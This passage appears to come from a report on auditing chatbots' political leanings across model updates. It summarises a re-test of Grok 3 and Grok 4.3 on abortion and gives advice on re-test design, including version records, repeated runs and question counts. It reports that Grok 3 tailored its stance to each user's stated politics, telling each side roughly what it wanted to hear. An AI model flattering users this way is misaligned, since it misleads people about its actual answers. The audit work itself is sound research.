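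Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* gave quizzes to seven chatbots and found that they had not changed significantly as politics in Washington shifted, with Grok the one noticeable exception. But Gemini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 repeatedly refused to answer, so the quizzes could hardly have detected a change in those two.

The July row comes from *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026), which also contains the best re-test of Grok. Timoneda had saved conversations with Grok 3 from February 2026. In July he repeated the same scripts with Grok 4.3 and used the same model to grade both sets. A scripted user first revealed a political identity in small talk, then asked about abortion and pressed twice for a direct answer. There were 50 conversations for each identity. Scores range from 0 (most anti-abortion) to 10 (most favourable to legal abortion).

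With refusals counted as 5, the average fell only slightly, from 5.10 to 4.72, or about 0.08 on a scale from −1 to +1. From that average, a developer might have reported that the update did not change Grok's politics. But its answers to users with different politics changed much more. When Grok 3 took a position, it averaged 9.2 with strongly liberal users and 1.9 with moderately conservative ones, so it told each side roughly what that side wanted to hear. Grok 4.3 gave liberals answers between 3.9 and 4.7, but it still sided with conservatives, averaging 3.58 with moderate ones and 0.83 with strong ones. It also refused to answer conservatives less often than Grok 3 had.

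This is good evidence of a change on one topic. As Timoneda says, it doesn't show what xAI intended. Other versions of Grok came out between the two, so nobody can tie the change to a particular update. He can't test this further now, because Grok 3 is no longer available to query.

### Designing a valid re-test

A re-test needs the same questions and conditions as the original test, and an exact record of which model answered. A much-discussed paper on ChatGPT's political bias actually tested an older GPT-3 model, according to a critique by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor that Willison (2023) passed on. A product name such as "ChatGPT" covers many versions. Aksoy and colleagues recommend dated version identifiers, which an API can supply but a consumer app often doesn't. In an app, the tester can at least record the date, the settings and the model's description of itself, and spread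 the test over several days.

Each question also needs several wordings and several runs, because a single run can be very misleading. Brookings' *The politics of AI* reports that ChatGPT refused to write a poem about Donald Trump in mid-April 2023 but agreed in early May. OpenAI might have changed the model, or the same model might sometimes agree and sometimes refuse. Twenty attempts on each date would have helped considerably to distinguish these explanations. Question order matters too. When Vasilyev sent identical prompts twice on the same day, a model's scores typically differed by 0.27 to 0.55 points, and reshuffling the questions the next day appeared to add 0.08 to 0.20 points to that difference.

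More runs can't make up for too few questions, though. Suppose an update's effect varies from question to question with a standard deviation of 0.4, and chance adds 0.3 to a single before-and-after comparison. With *n* questions and *r* runs of each, the standard error of the average change is

√[(0.4² + 0.3²/*r*) / *n*].

The error is 0.065 when 60 questions are each asked once. Asking each question ten times reduces it only to 0.053, while asking 240 questions once each reduces it to 0.032 and requires fewer than half as many answers. To detect a shift of 0.1 reliably, a developer needs an error well below 0.05, so the larger list is the better choice.

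The tester should also rerun the old version alongside the new one, if it is still available. If the old version's scores match its earlier ones, the test and the access route have probably stayed the same, and any difference between the versions comes from the models. With an open model, anyone can keep a copy of the weights for this purpose. The developer of a closed model decides how long old versions stay available, so outsiders need to save the full answers while they can. Saved answers also let the tester score both versions with the same grader model on the same day, so that updates to the grader don't affect the comparison.
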